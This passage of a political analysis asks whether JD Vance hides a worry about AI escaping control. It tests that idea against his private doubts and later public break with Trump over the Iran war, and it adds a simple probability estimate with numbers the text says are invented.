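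He also ruled out a machine takeover more firmly than loyalty to Trump required. Just after Trump announced an accord that included safety reviews, Vance said that nothing like Skynet was going to happen. He could instead have praised the accord as a precaution against AI that escapes control.

### The break over Iran

We can also test the loyalty explanation on the war with Iran, because Vance kept his doubts about it mostly private for months and then broke with Trump's line. In April 2026, The Atlantic reported that he had repeatedly questioned the Pentagon's account of the war in private meetings, including whether it was hiding how many missiles America had used up. *Vance Denies and Confirms Atlantic Reporting in One Breath* (Graham, 2026) retells the story. When reporters asked Vance in September about calling admirals and generals for their unvarnished views, he answered "of course,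 I do", according to IANS. *Vance publicly hints at his disagreement with Trump over Iran war* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in mid-October he still claimed that he and Trump were "aligned" on the war, but hinted at disagreement by saying that his role included questioning the reasons for it.

On 3 November Vance watched the midterm results with Trump at the White House. The next morning he wrote on X, "The reason we lost is the war," and called an earlier recommendation to end it "sound advice". Reuters' *Vance repudiates Iran war after US electoral defeat* (2026) also blamed the high cost of living for the defeat, so his explanation was too simple. Still, it was a remarkable post for a vice president while the president was considering whether to restart major combat. One of his allies had told Semafor that Vance hated the war but would probably stay loyal and accept the political damage.

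Vance's conduct in the months before that post makes the loyalty explanation more believable. He had shown that he could doubt a policy privately while claiming to agree with Trump, so his public agreement on AI is weak evidence of what he thinks. His conduct in the weeks after the post counts somewhat against the explanation. He had now defied Trump on a war, and four weeks later he talked at length about AI at Samford. There he asked for a law on free speech and talked about wealth, yet he is not known to have asked for safety tests or said that Trump was wrong to call the fears a hoax.

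On any reasonable guesses, that single month of silence can't settle much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the break with Trump someone thought Vance was equally likely to be hiding a serious worry about losing control of AI or to have no such worry. She might guess that there was a 40% chance he would voice a hidden worry within a month of the break, and a 5% chance he would say something similar without being worried. After a month of silence, the chance that he was hiding a worry would fall from 50% to about 39%.

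Vance also had reasons to avoid another public disagreement with Trump. Trump complained to aides that Vance should have defended the decision to go to war, and removed him from the Iran peace talks, according to Inquisitr's *Trump grows frustrated with Vance over Iran war critique, Times reports* (2026). In private, Trump praised Marco Rubio as a possible presidential candidate. Vance had just learned that he could lose influence and an endorsement by disagreeing in public, so he might have kept quiet about AI even if he was very worried.

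The break was also narrower than it first appeared. Vance blamed the war for an election loss. Five days later, Laffin (2026) wrote in *Does JD Vance think Trump was wrong to attack Iran?* that Vance still had to say whether the war had been worth it. According to Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Back on JD Vance’s Iran War Post* (2026), Trump told reporters, "He was right, other than one thing," and said Vance should have added that he would do it again.

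Vance spoke publicly only after the voters had, which fits electoral calculation at least as well as it fits conscience. If he is motivated by votes, he can be expected to break with Trump over AI once Republicans start losing elections over it. A sincere worry about losing control of AI could lead him to speak sooner if he came to think the danger was close, even if doing so hurt his chances in 2028.
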